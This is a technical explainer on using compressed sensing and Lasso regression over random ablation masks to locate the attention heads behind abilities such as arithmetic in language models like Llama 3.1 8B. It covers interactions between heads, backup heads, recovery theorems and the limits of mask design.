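# Compressed sensing for finding important components of neural networks: the sparsity and additivity assumptions and their limits

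## Finding the parts of a network that matter by switching them off

Compressed sensing is a signal-processing technique for reconstructing a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements than the list has entries, provided that most of the numbers are zero or close to it. Researchers have applied it to neural networks, where the list records how much each part of a network contributes to some ability, such as arithmetic. Each measurement consists of switching off a group of parts and recording how much worse the network performs. A large network has thousands of parts, so testing them one at a time is slow, and compressed sensing requires far fewer tests. The method assumes that only a few parts matter and that switching off several parts together does about as much damage as the sum of the damage from switching off each one alone, but either assumption can be false.

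### Transformers, attention heads and the residual stream

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then scores every token that might come next. In each layer, an attention stage moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately.

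The attention stage consists of several attention heads running in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much to draw from each earlier token, then copies a weighted mix of their information to that token's position. Some heads have recognisable functions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, one head tends to attend to the first number in an arithmetic problem and another to the second.

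Every head adds its output to the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. Later layers read from this sum and add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) show in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the output of an attention stage is exactly the sum of its heads' outputs, and they call the heads "independent and additive".

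The effects of removing heads need not add up, even though the heads' outputs do. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the MLPs and the normalisation steps (which rescale each vector according to its size) respond to the stream non-linearly, so a change in one layer alters what all the later layers contribute. Suppose two heads each add 1 to some quantity in the stream, and a later neuron switches on when that quantity reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1, removing either head alone doesn't affect the neuron, but removing both turns it off. If the threshold is 2, removing either head turns the neuron off, and removing the other as well makes no further difference.

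### Ablation and what it costs

Ablation, or knockout, means replacing a component's output during a run while leaving the rest of the network alone. A component is any part that researchers can switch off separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, or a filter in an image network. Some researchers replace the output with an average or a value from another input. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, replace a head's output with zeros, then measure the model's accuracy on a set of questions. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 78.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when intact, and 50.4% with one particular head switched off.

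The difference between those two figures is the damage. For any set S of components, write

D(S) = (score with everything intact) − (score with S ablated),

so that the damage from that one head is 28.1 points. A negative value means that the model did better without the component, which does happen.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so N = 1,024 heads. Testing them one at a time takes 1,024 evaluations, and Bair and colleagues ran the model on about 100 problems for each evaluation. A greedy search is more careful. It tests every head, permanently switches off the one whose removal does the most damage, tests the others again with that head missing, and repeats until it has k heads. Later rounds can reveal heads that matter only once others are removed. The whole search takes about N × k evaluations, or 5,120 for five heads.

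Neither search covers every combination of heads. This model has 523,776 pairs of heads and 2 to the power 1,024 possible sets, a number with 309 digits. Testing every combination is feasible only for a handful of components. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, did so for ten units, which have 1,024 combinations, in an experiment on GPT-2, an older language model. Bair and colleagues searched the whole of Llama 3.1 8B using only 100 to 400 evaluations, each with a different group of heads switched off.

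### Eight heads, three knockouts

A search can use fewer evaluations than there are heads by testing them in groups. The statistician Robert Dorfman began the study of group testing in 1943, as a way to find the few defective items in a population by testing pooled samples. The simplest version needs only binary numbers.

Suppose a model has eight heads, exactly one of which matters. We number the heads 0 to 7 and write each number with three binary digits. Knockout A switches off every head whose first digit is 1, knockout B every head whose second digit is 1, and knockout C every head whose third digit is 1.

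| Knockout | 0 (000) | 1 (001) | 2 (010) | 3 (011) | 4 (100) | 5 (101) | 6 (110) | 7 (111) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that head 5 is the one that matters. The score drops under A, stays the same under B and drops under C. Writing 1 for a drop and 0 for no drop gives 101, which is 5 in binary. This takes three evaluations instead of eight, not counting the one run of the intact model that both methods need. None of the knockouts includes head 0, so three results without a drop identify it only because we assumed that some head matters.

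Each row of the table is a mask, which lists the components that one evaluation switches off together. The whole table is a measurement matrix. Cheraghchi and Ribeiro (2019), in *Simple Codes and Sparse Recovery with Fast Decoding*, call this one a bit-test matrix. Doubling the number of heads requires only one more knockout, so ten would be enough for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

The ten-knockout version would fail on a real model because every mask would remove 512 heads. A language model that has lost half its heads can do hardly anything, so all ten scores would be at the bottom of the scale. Practical masks are much smaller. Bair and colleagues mostly switched off 1% to 5% of the heads at a time.

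The scheme also fails when two heads matter. Suppose removing head 1 or head 6 lowers the score by 10 points, and removing both lowers it by 20. Knockouts A and B remove head 6, knockout C removes head 1, and all three scores fall by 10. The reading is 111, so the scheme picks out head 7, which does nothing. Cheraghchi and Ribeiro call this a collision. One more knockout, of head 7 alone, would expose the mistake. Compressed sensing in effect deals with collisions systematically, by using more masks, choosing the groups at random, and measuring how far each score drops as well as whether it drops.

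Backup is a harder problem. Suppose heads 3 and 5 do the same job, so the model works without either one but not without both. Knockout A removes only head 5 of the pair and knockout B removes only head 3, so the score doesn't fall in either case. Knockout C removes both, and the score falls. The reading is 001, which points to head 1, another irrelevant head. If the pair is heads 3 and 4 instead, no knockout removes both, so the score never falls and the test misses them.

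Going back to testing heads one at a time would not help, since removing any one of the eight would cause no damage. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. A backup head that is completely dormant in the intact model can look identical to an irrelevant head on every single-head measurement (its activity, its gradient and the damage from removing it). Telling the two apart requires an evaluation in which the head being backed up is missing too.

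### When damages do not add

The amount by which a pair of components departs from simple addition is its interaction:

I(a, b) = D({a, b}) − D({a}) − D({b}).

The joint damage is super-additive (greater than the sum of the separate damages) when the interaction is positive, and sub-additive (less than that sum) when it is negative. The table gives invented figures for a model that scores 60 out of 100 when intact.

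| Heads a and b | D({a}) | D({b}) | Sum | D({a, b}) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contribute separately | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| back each other up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | +30 |
| are both needed for one step | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| together push the score to zero | 40 | 40 | 80 | 60 | −20 |

The last two rows have the same sign for different reasons. In the third row, either knockout alone breaks the step, so adding the other does no further damage. In the fourth, the heads may be unrelated, but the score cannot go any lower.

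Interactions of both signs occur in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, on a task where it must finish a sentence with the right name. Gong and colleagues report that removing one group of heads together with its backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum from removing them separately. On the same task, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined 36 pairs in which one head relies on information from the other, and found that all 36 interactions were negative.

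The interaction among three components is the joint damage left after subtracting their three single damages and three pair interactions, and interactions among four or more are defined in the same way. The damage from any set is then exactly the sum of its members' single damages and the interactions of every pair, triple and larger group inside it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces a component's output with the value it takes on a different input. The result follows from how interactions are defined, so it holds for any network. A list of single-head damages leaves out all the interactions, and a set of five heads has 26 possible interactions in addition to its 5 single damages.

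Papers use "redundancy" for both positive and negative interactions, so a reader who relies on the word alone will get the sign of some results backwards. Aghilar and colleagues use it for heads that can substitute for each other. They measure how much adding a head to a set already present helps. Two substitutes help less together than the sum of their separate gains, so their interaction is negative. Measuring the damage from removing heads instead makes the same pair's interaction positive, because removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

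*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a paper on medical language models, measures the effects of removing components but still calls a negative interaction redundancy, reasoning that when two effects overlap, their joint effect must be smaller than their sum. Its one clear case, in which the joint damage was about 24% below the sum, rests on a single unreplicated measurement. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of models that flatter their users, uses "redundant hub" for three heads that can substitute for one another, and treats joint damage greater than the sum as a sign that heads depend on each other.

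*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small transformer that classifies the sprays of particles from collisions. It also uses "redundancy" for sub-additive damage, and explains that when one head is off, the other partly compensates. But compensation would make the single damages small relative to the joint damage, so the damage would be super-additive.

The figures are also odd, because removing two heads in the first layer does the same damage as removing only the weaker one. The joint damage is 0.732, while the separate damages sum to 2.244. Working back from the other sums in the same table gives about 1.51 for the stronger head alone and about 0.73 for the weaker. The same match, to within rounding, occurs in all four pairs of heads that share a layer and in none of the other pairs. It is hard to think of a mechanism in the network that would produce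 this in all four, but a bug that let the second knockout in a layer cancel the first would produce it every time. That is an inference from the arithmetic, but it makes those four large negative values poor evidence about the network. With any such paper, it is safest to ignore the label and check whether the joint damage is above or below the sum of the separate damages.

### The two assumptions

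Bair and colleagues state two assumptions, sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only k of the N components have a sizeable effect on the task, with k much smaller than N. Additivity means that the damage from switching off a set of components is approximately the sum of the damages from switching off each one alone. The paper also uses "sparsity" for a separate quantity, the fraction of heads that a mask switches off, so a "sparsity" of 0.02 means that each mask switches off about 20 of the 1,024 heads.

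Together they turn the search into a problem in linear regression. Each evaluation supplies one equation: the score equals the intact score, minus the damages of whichever heads the mask removed, plus an error. The interactions all go into the error, as noise. There are far more unknown damages than equations, so ordinary regression has no unique answer, and the method relies on the Lasso, a regression with a penalty that pushes most of the estimates to zero. (Compressed sensing has another use in interpretability, as a theory of how many features one layer of neurons can store, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, develop, but that is a different question from which components matter.)

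Bair and colleagues claim only that the influence of the few important heads is close enough to linear for the regression to find them. This is a weaker requirement than all heads combining linearly, but a backup pair can still violate it.

The sparsity and additivity assumptions can fail separately. A model in which a thousand heads each contributed a tenth of a point, independently, would be perfectly additive but not sparse. The eight-head model with a backup pair is sparse in the ordinary sense, because the task depends on only two heads, but it is far from additive. Without additivity, the number of heads that matter, k, can depend on which heads are already off. In the eight-head model, single knockouts give a k of zero if all the heads start on, and one if head 3 is already missing.

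## What recovery theorems guarantee when effects are few and add up

If only a few heads matter and the damage from removing each one adds up, finding them is a linear algebra problem. Mathematicians solved several versions of it between 2004 and 2010, and their theorems explain why 100 knockouts might be enough for 1,024 heads. However, most of these theorems concern measurement matrices very different from a table of ablation masks, and the difference matters at this size.

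### Fewer equations than unknowns

Let M be the number of masks and Φ the measurement matrix, with Φ_ij = 1 if mask i switches off head j and 0 otherwise. The score under mask i is

y_i = b + Σ_j Φ_ij x_j + ε_i, or y = b + Φx + ε for short.

Here b is the intact score and x_j is the change in the score from removing head j alone, which is the damage D({j}) with its sign reversed. The noise ε_i is the difference between the measured score and the sum. With only 100 masks, infinitely many lists of 1,024 effects fit the scores perfectly.

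A smaller case shows how sparsity helps. Mask A removes heads 1 and 2, mask B removes heads 2 and 3, and each mask lowers the score by 10 points. If effects add up, heads 1, 2 and 3 could account for 10 − t, t and 10 − t points, for any t. Only t = 10 puts all the damage on one head, so if we know that just one head matters, it must be head 2.

Checking every small set of heads in this way is infeasible for a real model, since there are 9.3 trillion ways to choose five heads from 1,024. The usual shortcut is to minimise the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the effects. In the example the L1 norm is 10 when t = 10 and 20 when t = 0, so minimising it picks out head 2. Minimising the sum of squares instead would give damages of 3.3, 6.7 and 3.3, because squaring penalises one large effect more than several small ones with the same total. The L1 shortcut can give the wrong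 answer, since it would still choose head 2 if heads 1 and 3 really did 10 points of damage each.

Real scores never fit exactly, so the Lasso trades the fit against the L1 norm. Bair and colleagues choose the x and β₀ that minimise

(1/2M) Σ_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j Φ_ij x_j)² + λ Σ_j |x_j|.

The first term is half the average squared gap between the actual and predicted scores. The second is the L1 norm multiplied by λ, which sets how much the fit must improve to justify a larger effect. If λ is zero, nothing favours a sparse answer, and if λ is very large, every effect comes out as zero. The intercept β₀, which is not penalised, estimates b. It also includes the average effect of minor heads, so if each mask removes 20 of them and each removal lowers the score by 0.1 points, β₀ ends up about 2 points below the intact score.

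Bair and colleagues set the penalty λ to 0.01. For a head that is off in two masks out of 100, this shrinks the estimated effect by about 0.01 × 100/2, or half a point, assuming the scores are percentages. If they ran from 0 to 1, the same penalty would shrink almost any effect to zero. Such a light penalty leaves many nonzero coefficients that are only noise, so they rank the coefficients and keep the five most negative. They report that heavier penalties set too many coefficients to zero for the ranking to work.

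### When the L1 norm finds the right answer

The measurement matrix affects whether the true list of effects has the smallest L1 norm of all the lists that fit the measurements. In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) proved a guarantee for signals measured at randomly chosen frequencies. If only k of a signal's N entries are non-zero, minimising the L1 norm recovers the signal exactly, with high probability, from on the order of k log N frequencies.

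Choosing the frequencies at random is important. One of their counterexamples is a signal of √N evenly spaced spikes, whose frequency content is also √N evenly spaced spikes. With N = 1,024, measuring only the 992 frequencies between the 32 spikes in its frequency content would give zero every time, so no method could distinguish the signal from one that is zero everywhere.

The same three authors gave a more general condition in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (2005). First rescale the matrix so that its columns have length 1. The restricted isometry constant δ_k is the smallest number for which

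(1 − δ_k) ‖c‖² ≤ ‖Φ_T c‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k) ‖c‖²

holds for every set T of at most k columns and every list of coefficients c, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. When δ_k is small, any k columns behave almost like perpendicular vectors.

When δ_2k is below 1, two different lists of effects, each with k non-zero entries, cannot predict the same scores. If they did, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and Φ would map it to zero, which would violate the left-hand inequality.

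If the noise has total length η and δ_3k + 3δ_4k < 2, the theorem guarantees that the L1 solution lies within Cη of the truth, where C is about 8.8 when δ_4k is 1/5. The proof bounds the error h, which is the estimate minus the truth. Both the estimate and the truth fit the scores to within η, so Φh has length at most 2η. The estimate's L1 norm is also no larger than the truth's, so the L1 norm of h on the irrelevant heads is at most its L1 norm on the important ones. This keeps h concentrated on a few entries. Restricted isometry then ensures that Φh is not much shorter than h, so h must also be short.

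The theorem has a version for lists that are only approximately sparse. At the same value of δ_4k, the error is at most

12.0 η + 8.8 × (sum of all effects outside the k largest, ignoring signs)/√k.

The last term stays small for a compressible vector, one whose entries fall off quickly when sorted by size. Donoho (2006), in *Compressed Sensing*, showed that on the order of k log N measurements recover such a vector nearly as accurately as knowing its k largest entries in advance. He also proved that choosing each measurement based on earlier ones helps very little. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, obtained a similar result for Gaussian measurements, whose entries are drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, and showed that in general no other set of the same number of measurements does better.

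The bound can be too loose to be useful when there is a long tail of small, similar effects. Suppose five heads matter and removing each of the other 1,019 lowers the score by 0.1 points. The tail sums to 102 points, which makes the last term of the bound about 400 points on a 100-point scale. That is a worst case, and the intercept would absorb most of such a uniform tail, leaving the variation between minor heads. If their effects have a standard deviation of τ, a mask that removes 20 of them adds noise of about 4.5τ.

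A small total error still doesn't guarantee the right list of heads, as Wainwright (2009) points out in *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*. He studied when the Lasso finds exactly the right entries with the right signs. One requirement, called incoherence, is that regressing any irrelevant head's column on the important heads' columns gives coefficients whose absolute values sum to less than 1. Otherwise, the Lasso may use the irrelevant head as a substitute for the important ones. The smallest important effect must also be large enough to be detected despite the noise and the shrinkage from the penalty.

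For Gaussian matrices, Wainwright's 2006 preprint gives a sharp threshold:

M = 2k ln(N − k) + k + 1.

As the problem grows, the probability of success tends to 1 above this number of measurements and to 0 below it. For five heads out of 1,024, the formula gives 75 measurements, and 100 would be enough for up to six heads.

### What "order k log(N/k)" leaves out

Candes and colleagues' condition holds with overwhelming probability for random Gaussian matrices and matrices of random plus and minus signs once M is of order k log(N/k). Bair and colleagues cite this rate and say it "informally motivates" their approach. With k = 5 and N = 1,024, k ln(N/k) is about 27.

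The number of masks needed also depends on the constant that "of order" leaves out. Candes and colleagues give an explicit constant for their Fourier theorem. If the chance of failure is to shrink like 1/N, it implies about 2,050 measurements for five non-zero entries out of 1,024, twice as many as there are unknowns. But in their simulations, the recovery rate was above 90% once there were eight measurements per non-zero entry, which would be 40 here.

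The restricted isometry theorem is just as conservative. It doesn't cover five heads and 100 measurements, even for a Gaussian matrix. With 100 rows, a typical set of 20 columns can stretch a squared length by a factor of about 2.1, so δ_20 is above 1, while the theorem requires it to be below 2/3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Wainwright's threshold shows that the Lasso can succeed well outside it.

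The rate k log(N/k) also doesn't account for noise. Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, proved lower limits on the number of measurements that any method needs, however much computation it uses. When the smallest important effect is well below the noise, halving that effect roughly quadruples the number of measurements required.

The number of masks the theory suggests also depends on the value assumed for k. For *ProxySPEX*, a method for finding interactions, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) assumed that the number of important terms grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. They used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, which would be 20,480 to 81,920 for 1,024 components. They describe the compressed sensing bounds as "not directly applicable" to their setting and use them only as a rule of thumb.

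### Masks that are mostly zeros

In a Gaussian matrix every measurement involves every unknown, and the entries average zero. Ablation masks contain only zeros and ones, and at a mask rate of p = 0.02, 98% of the entries are zeros. Fitting an intercept is enough to correct for the non-zero average, because it has the same effect as subtracting each column's mean, which turns the ones into 0.98 and the zeros into −0.02.

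The scarcity of ones is a bigger problem, because a mask that removes none of the important heads gives little information about where they are. Wang and colleagues analysed matrices in which a fraction γ of the entries are non-zero, and found that the number of measurements needed depends on γk, the average number of important components per measurement. If γk grows with the size of the problem, sparse matrices need about as many measurements as dense ones. If it shrinks towards zero fast enough, every method needs far more. Here γ = p = 0.02 and k = 5, so γk is only 0.1. The results are asymptotic and assume that the non-zero entries are Gaussian rather than ones, so they don't give the number of measurements this design needs.

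A counting argument shows how the number of masks needed depends on the fraction of heads each mask removes. Identifying five heads out of 1,024 takes about 43 bits of information. Suppose the five have equal effects and there is no noise, so that each score reveals only how many of the five the mask removed. If masks removed half the heads, that count would carry about 2.2 bits, and any method would need at least 20 masks. If each head is removed with probability p = 0.02, about 90% of masks remove none of the five, and the count carries only 0.48 bits. The minimum rises to about 90 masks, more than three times the 27 given by k ln(N/k). Denser masks would be more informative, but the model doesn't work with half its heads missing.

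The most favourable result for the Lasso is in *High-dimensional Variable Selection with Sparse Random Projections* by Omidiran and Wainwright (2010). They again filled the non-zero entries with Gaussian values, and proved that the threshold of about 2k ln(N − k) still holds for any fixed γ, and even when γ shrinks slowly as the problem grows. But their example of a shrinking γ gives 0.81 for 1,024 heads, far above 0.02.

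They also proved that no method reliably recovers the signs of the effects unless the number of non-zero entries per column, multiplied by the square of the smallest effect in units of noise, grows without limit. The same reasoning applies directly to ablation. If a head is off in only two masks, then even if we knew every other head's effect exactly, we would have only two noisy measurements of that head's effect, and averaging them would reduce the noise by a factor of only 1.4.

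For matrices of zeros and ones there is a separate theory, based on expanders. Suppose each head is off in d masks. The design is an expander if small groups of heads overlap little, so that any g heads, up to some limit s, appear in at least (1 − e)dg different masks. Berinde, Gilbert and colleagues (2008), in *Combining geometry and combinatorics*, showed that such matrices satisfy a restricted isometry property in the L1 norm instead of Euclidean length, and used it to obtain recovery guarantees. *On the construction of sparse matrices from expander graphs* (2018) gives the inequality as

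(1 − 2e) ‖x‖₁ < ‖Φx‖₁/d < ‖x‖₁

for every x with at most s non-zero entries, where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm. It requires e to be below 1/2. Two heads that are off in exactly the same masks have e = 1/2, since they appear in d masks where separate heads would appear in 2d. The lower bound then falls to zero and guarantees nothing.

### One hundred masks for 1,024 heads

N, M and p determine how often that happens, but Bair and colleagues don't report the calculation. For mathematics problems on Llama 3.1 8B, they settled on 100 masks at p = 0.02, so each head is off in about two masks.

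They tried two ways of building the masks. Independent sampling makes a separate random choice about whether to remove each head in each mask. By chance, 13% of heads, about 136, would never be removed, so the scores would contain no information about them. Balanced sampling, which they call stratified, removes every head about the same number of times. The table compares the minimum they recommend (first row) with the settings they chose for this model. The last two columns assume balanced sampling with masks otherwise chosen at random.

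| Masks | p | Heads off per mask | Removals per head | Heads never off, independent sampling | Possible columns | Expected pairs of heads with identical columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 37% | 100 | 4,740 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 20 | 2 | 13% | 4,950 | 106 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 13% | 19,900 | 26 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 51 | 5 | 0.6% | 75 million | 0 |

Bair and colleagues recommend at least 100 masks at p = 0.01 so that each head can be measured once. But each head is then switched off only alongside the same nine or so others, so the scores cannot be used to tell the heads in that group apart.

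At p = 0.02, each head's two masks can be chosen from the 100 in 4,950 ways, so 1,024 heads produce about 106 pairs with identical columns. No algorithm can tell the two heads in such a pair apart. Each head has about a 19% chance of sharing its column with another, so among five important heads we should expect about one to do so. The Lasso objective has the same value however an effect is divided between two heads with identical columns. The default solver in scikit-learn, the library that Bair and colleagues used, updates coefficients in order, so it will tend to give the whole effect to whichever head comes first in the list.

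With 4,950 possible pairs of masks, each of the 1,024 heads can be removed in a different pair, but some pairs of heads will still be confused with others. Suppose head a is off in masks 1 and 2, b in masks 3 and 4, c in masks 1 and 3, and d in masks 2 and 4. If only a and b matter, and removing either lowers the score by 10 points, the score falls by 10 under all four masks. It would fall by the same amounts if c and d were the heads that mattered. If we treat masks as points and heads as lines joining them, a standard result in graph theory shows that at most 523 heads can avoid every such foursome. Therefore, with 100 masks and two removals per head, no arrangement of 1,024 heads can guarantee that every pair of important heads is identifiable.

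A typical pair has better odds than that. Two dominant heads usually appear in four different masks, and the other 96 masks rule out most of the irrelevant heads. If noise is low and no removal improves the score, a head remains a candidate only if both its masks are among the four. That is true of 6 of the 4,950 possible columns, so about 1.2 irrelevant heads remain on average. These heads also violate Wainwright's incoherence condition, since each either has the same two masks as a dominant head or shares one mask with each of the two. With five important heads, about nine irrelevant heads remain, and the regression has to use the sizes of the score drops to distinguish them from the important ones.

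If all the effects are harmful and b is known, the L1 penalty can't help choose between lists of effects that fit the scores exactly. Every head is in two masks, so each of these lists has an L1 norm of half the total drop.

Noise makes recovery harder. When Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from the model as a control, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. If the effects are independent and add up, removing 20 heads would give a standard deviation of about 12. Averaged over two masks, the largest apparent effect among a thousand irrelevant heads would then be a drop about 27 points larger than average. The single head whose removal lowers accuracy by 28.1 points barely exceeds that. The estimate is crude, and the regression can do better by attributing some of the variation to other heads, but effects of 5 or 10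 points are likely to be hard to distinguish from false positives.

The theorems support the general idea that a few random knockouts can locate a few additive effects, but they don't give a probability of success for 100 masks at p = 0.02. The evidence for the fifth head on the list is also much weaker than for a dominant one. Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. A designer can find heads with identical columns in the mask table and redraw those columns before running the model, and testing the ten leading candidates one at a time takes only ten more evaluations.

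## What interactions between components do to a linear fit

When Bair and colleagues fit a linear model to the scores, part of each interaction between heads goes into the coefficients, where it raises or lowers the estimated importance of the heads involved. The rest ends up in the noise, which is how they treat the whole interaction. The mask rate p determines how much goes into the coefficients. At rates of a few percent, the estimates are nearly right for heads that depend on each other but badly wrong for heads that can compensate for each other.

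### What the fitted coefficient measures

The damage from removing a set S of heads is

D(S) = Σ_i D({i}) + Σ_{i<j} I(i, j) + Σ_{i<j<k} I(i, j, k) + …,

where each sum runs over the members of S. This is the Möbius expansion. The interaction of any set T is

I(T) = Σ_{A⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|A|} D(A).

Let m_i be 1 if a mask removes head i and 0 if it doesn't. The pair term becomes I(i, j) m_i m_j, since the product is 1 only when both heads are removed. Suppose each mask removes each head independently with probability p, and we fit a linear model by least squares to a very large number of masks. Because the removals are independent, the coefficient of head i is the average damage in masks that remove it minus the average damage in masks that don't.

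The expansion gives this difference term by term. Terms without head i have the same average in both groups, so they cancel. D({i}) is present in every mask of the first group and none of the second. The pair term I(i, j) contributes only when the mask also removes j, which happens in a fraction p of the first group, and a triple needs two other heads to be off, which happens in a fraction p². So the coefficient, counted as damage, is

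β_i = D({i}) + p Σ_j I(i, j) + p² Σ_{j<k} I(i, j, k) + …

*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) derives the same formula in game theory. The Banzhaf index measures a player's power in a game where players form coalitions, such as a vote. Here the heads are the players, a mask is a coalition, and the damage is what the coalition achieves. The ordinary index corresponds to p = 0.5, where every set of heads is equally likely. As p approaches zero, β_i approaches D({i}), the damage that a one-at-a-time test measures.

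Marichal and Mathonet also show that the index is an average marginal effect, so β_i is the average extra damage from removing head i when the model has already lost a random fraction p of its other heads. For Llama 3.1 8B at p = 0.02, about 20 other heads are already missing. Small interactions can therefore matter if there are many of them. The pair part of the formula is about 20 times the average interaction between head i and the others, so an average of −0.1 points would lower the coefficient by 2 points.

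### A backup pair and a serial pair

Suppose two heads back each other up perfectly, and removing both lowers performance by 40 points, so their interaction is +40. If neither interacts with any other component, each has a coefficient of 40p, which is 0.8 at p = 0.02 and 20 at p = 0.5.

The two heads in the earlier example that are both needed for one step form a serial pair. Removing either or both lowers performance by 30 points, so the interaction is −30 and each head has a coefficient of 30 − 30p, which is 29.4 at p = 0.02.

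| Mask rate p | Heads off, out of 1,024 | Coefficient, backup pair | Coefficient, serial pair | Masks per joint removal of a given pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.8 | 29.4 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 2 | 28.5 | 400 |
| 0.10 | 102 | 4 | 27 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 512 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

At a low mask rate, the regression therefore finds components that depend on each other in series but misses backups. Additivity is equally false for both pairs, in the sense that the interaction is as large as the biggest damage involved. But the backup pair's effect of 0.8 points is far too small to notice when noise alone can produce apparent effects of more than 20 points in 100 masks.

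Larger groups make the contrast stronger. If five heads are all needed for one step, removing one of them matters only when the other four are still on, so each has a coefficient of 30(1 − p)⁴, which is 27.7 at p = 0.02 and 1.9 at p = 0.5. If any one of three heads can do a job worth 40 points, each has a coefficient of 40p². At p = 0.02, that coefficient is 0.016, and a mask removes all three heads only once in 125,000 evaluations on average.

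### Why the leftover noise is rare and large

A little algebra separates the part of a pair's interaction that goes into the coefficients from the part that is left over as noise:

I m_a m_b = pI m_a + pI m_b − p²I + I(m_a − p)(m_b − p).

The first two terms shift the two coefficients. The third shifts the intercept, by only 0.016 points for the backup pair at p = 0.02. The last term is the noise. It averages zero and is uncorrelated with whether the mask removes any particular head, so its effect on the coefficients averages out with enough masks. Marichal and Mathonet show that interactions of every order leave remainders of this form, with one factor of (m − p) for each head in the interaction.

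The remainder is a fixed function of the mask, unlike ordinary measurement noise. Running the same mask again on the same questions reproduces it exactly, so only new masks can reduce its effect on the fit.

The remainder is also very unevenly distributed across masks. For the backup pair at p = 0.02, it is +38.4 points when both heads are off, −0.8 when one is off, and almost zero otherwise. Its standard deviation is only 0.8 points, which greatly understates the error when both heads are off. Only 1 in 2,500 masks turns off both heads, but these masks account for 96% of the variance.

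An experiment with 100 masks has a 96% chance of never removing the two heads together. The scores are then the same as if both heads were irrelevant, so no regression method can detect the pair's effect. In the other 4% of experiments, one mask scores 40 points lower than it otherwise would. If each head is off in two masks, the average damage for each head is then about 20 points. The theoretical coefficient of 0.8 is the average over these two outcomes, and a single experiment will almost never produce a value close to it.

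Even the lucky experiment doesn't identify the pair, because the other 18 or so heads in the same mask also have one bad score and one normal one. A researcher who notices the outlier can find the pair by rerunning that mask about 20 times, restoring a different head each time. Restoring either member of the pair brings the score back.

Many weak interactions would behave more like ordinary noise. A mask that removes 20 heads contains about 200 pairs. If their interactions varied independently with a standard deviation of half a point, they would add noise with a standard deviation of about 7 points to every score. This would make weak heads harder to detect, but it wouldn't systematically hide any particular head.

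A linear model can also fit well overall while missing hidden backups. At p = 0.02, the best linear model explains 99% of the variance in damage from the serial pair but only 4% of the variance from the backup pair. In a model containing only these two pairs, it would still explain 97% of the total variance, because the backup pair contributes so little of it at this mask rate.

### Raising the mask rate until the score hits the floor

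Masks that remove more heads also remove more pairs of heads together. At p = 0.02, 100 masks remove about 4% of all pairs at least once, and at p = 0.05 they remove about 22%. At p = 0.5, about a quarter of the masks would remove any given pair, and a backup head would be as easy to find as a moderately important ordinary head.

Bair and colleagues tried mask rates of up to 10% and warn that removing too many heads harms performance so much that the important ones become impossible to recover. For each of the 24 combinations of model and task, they chose the mask rate by how much removing the resulting top heads harmed performance. They chose 1% or 2% for 17 combinations and 5% for the other seven.

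The control experiment with random heads suggests why none ended up higher. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 1.2 points per head removed. At that rate, a mask with 20 heads would lower the score by 24 points, one with 51 heads would lower it by 61, and one with about 65 heads, or 6% of the total, would reduce it from 78.5 to zero. This extrapolation is rough because the damage may not keep growing at the same rate, but it puts the limit in about the right place.

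Once the score is near zero, removing more components cannot noticeably lower it. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is higher, at about 25%, because guessing gets that many right. At low mask rates, a floor barely distorts the coefficients of two important heads. In the earlier example, removing either head lowers the score by 40 points, and removing both lowers it to zero. The interaction of −20 reduces each coefficient only from 40 to 39.6 at p = 0.02.

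The damage from the rest of the mask is a bigger problem. By the same extrapolation, a mask at p = 0.05 leaves the model with about 17 points, so the strongest mathematics head can't remove the 28.1 points there that it removes by itself. Its coefficient would shrink accordingly, and so would the other heads' coefficients. A few heads make this worse because they break almost every task, and any mask containing one of them provides little information about the other heads.

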